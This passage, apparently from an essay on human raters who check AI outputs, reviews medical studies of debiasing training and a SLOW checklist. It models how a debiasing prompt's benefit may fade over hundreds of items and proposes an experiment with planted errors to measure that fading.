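None of these differences was significant. Trained and control students both offered a second diagnosis at least as often when the patient had only one problem as when there was a second one to find, so they apparently couldn't tell when more searching was worthwhile. The control group was small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Sherbino and colleagues also didn't randomise the students, but gave the training to the first eight groups that came through the emergency department and used the next three for comparison.

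Other medical studies have had better results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals who learned about biases made fewer errors in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites a non-randomised study by Chew and colleagues, in which medical students taught about biases did better than others on five cases designed to trigger them. The training in Jenkins's trial covered one diagnosis the professionals already knew about, which may have made it easier to apply.

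*The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (Norman, 2016) concludes that teaching people to recognise biases doesn't reduce diagnostic errors, while helping them reorganise their medical knowledge has small but consistent benefits. Jenkins's trial is evidence against the first claim. The second is consistent with evidence that people checking AI answers often make mistakes because they don't know the relevant facts.

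### A checklist after every case

*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) came closest to testing a prompt on every item. Doctors and medical students were randomly assigned to solve ten online cases with or without a checklist called SLOW. Those with the checklist had to complete it after each case before they could continue. Its questions were whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst case would be. It therefore worked much like a compulsory consider-the-opposite prompt with some extra questions, and it didn't depend on people remembering a seminar.

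People with the checklist got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 for people without it. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.94 fewer cases to 0.45 more, which rules out the one-case improvement the researchers had hoped for. In separate interviews, doctors liked the checklist and felt it made them more thoughtful. Their favourable opinions were a poor guide to accuracy, as were those of people who answered questions about an AI's plan.

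The checklist added an average of only 11 seconds per case, which was not a statistically significant difference. O'Sullivan and Schofield suspect that people clicked through it. About three quarters of those who started the trial dropped out or gave unusable answers, and the 76 who remained were probably more patient than most. If patient volunteers start skimming a checklist within ten cases, paid raters could well do the same within a few hundred.

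The results for individual cases weakly suggest that the checklist's effect worsened over time. On the first five cases, people with the checklist gave 59 correct answers in total and people without it gave 58. On the last five, the totals were 47 with the checklist and 62 without it. If people worked through the cases in numerical order, the checklist may have gone from useless to harmful as they grew tired of it. But the later cases tested different biases, and a gap of this size could be due to chance.

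### What raters would need to have in common with the people in these studies

The most successful training gave people immediate feedback on their own mistakes. Raters rarely get such feedback. A company could provide it by planting errors in the outputs they review, although raters might then learn to spot planted errors and little else.

The studies also gave people the information they needed. A student who compared the two racing charts could work out the answer, and Bishop and colleagues' students could see that an argument had no control group. Raters often lack such information, so training is more likely to carry over for raters who know the subject or have time to look things up.

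The training also targeted the wrong bias for many rating jobs. None of the 12 studies that Korteling and colleagues reviewed tried to reduce automation bias, and neither did Bishop and colleagues' class. Someone who has learned to question their own hypotheses may still trust a machine's answers, particularly if the machine is usually right.

Raters also have different incentives from the students. The business students volunteered for free training, and the critical thinking students were working for grades. A rater paid a fixed amount per item has a reason to drop any habit that slows them down, even one they learned well.

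Training is best suited to raters who check one kind of claim for a long time, such as whether a cited source supports a sentence. They could practise on examples with known answers, and the work would closely resemble the practice. A company could then add a prompt to remind them to use what they learned, since training alone provides no reminder. This combination is plausible because Bishop and colleagues' students spent most of the semester learning to recognise when a rule applied, and a prompt could reduce how much of this raters need to learn. To test it, researchers could randomly assign raters to receive the training, the prompt, both or neither.

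### The five-hundredth prompt

None of these experiments followed people through hundreds of prompted items. *Do we debias ourselves*, a study of repeated reasoning problems, notes that researchers usually present the classic bias problems only once. It also notes that people might improve with repetition even without feedback, so a prompt's effect could change because the raters have changed.

A calculation shows how badly a short test could mislead a company. Suppose a prompt's effect halves with every 200 items that a rater checks. Over N items, the average effect, as a share of the effect at the start, is

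(1 − 2^(−N/200)) / (0.693 × N/200)

| Items per rater | Average effect, as a share of the initial effect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 98% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 200 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 28% |
| 2,000 | 14% |

Suppose the benefit of a debiasing prompt halves every 200 items. The decline would be hard to detect in an experiment with 50 items, but a rater who checked 2,000 would get about a seventh of the benefit expected from that experiment. Half of the total benefit would come from the first 200 items. If each prompt took 30 seconds, the rater would spend less than two hours on the prompts for those 200 items and 15 hours on the prompts for the other 1,800. This halving rate is invented, and the real one could be much slower or faster. A company that measured it could decide when to stop showing the prompt, or whether to show it less often.

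The good and bad effects of a prompt may also fade at different speeds. A prompt might at first make raters reject an extra 20% of wrong answers and an extra 10% of right ones, which improves accuracy if more than a third of answers are wrong. After a few weeks, raters might stop looking for real objections but remain generally suspicious, and reject an extra 10% of both. The prompt would then improve accuracy only if more than half the answers were wrong. A company that checked only whether the prompt still changed verdicts would miss this decline.

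To measure habituation, a company could show the prompt on a random half of each rater's items for the whole project, and include some wrong answers that it had planted. A shrinking gap between prompted and unprompted items could mean two very different things:

| | Wrong answers caught with the prompt | Wrong answers caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 40% | 20% |
| Sixth week, if raters have stopped responding | 22% | 20% |
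| Sixth week, if raters now look for objections unprompted | 40% | 38% |

The gap falls from 20 points to two in both cases, but in the first the prompt has stopped working, while in the second it has worked so well that raters no longer need it and the company could remove it. A separate group that never saw the prompt would show whether practice alone had raised the figure for unprompted items. Practice may have done so, since Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers improved enough with experience that search results and quotations no longer helped them.

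The test needs a moderate number of raters. If 100 people each checked ten planted errors a week with the prompt and ten without it, the weekly difference in the share of errors caught would typically vary by about two percentage points by chance, or somewhat more if raters differ in how they respond to the prompt. Raters would also have to check correct answers, so that the company could tell whether the prompt improved their judgment or only made them more suspicious. In the final week, the company could remove the prompt for half the raters to measure retention, and give everyone a batch on an unfamiliar subject to measure transfer.
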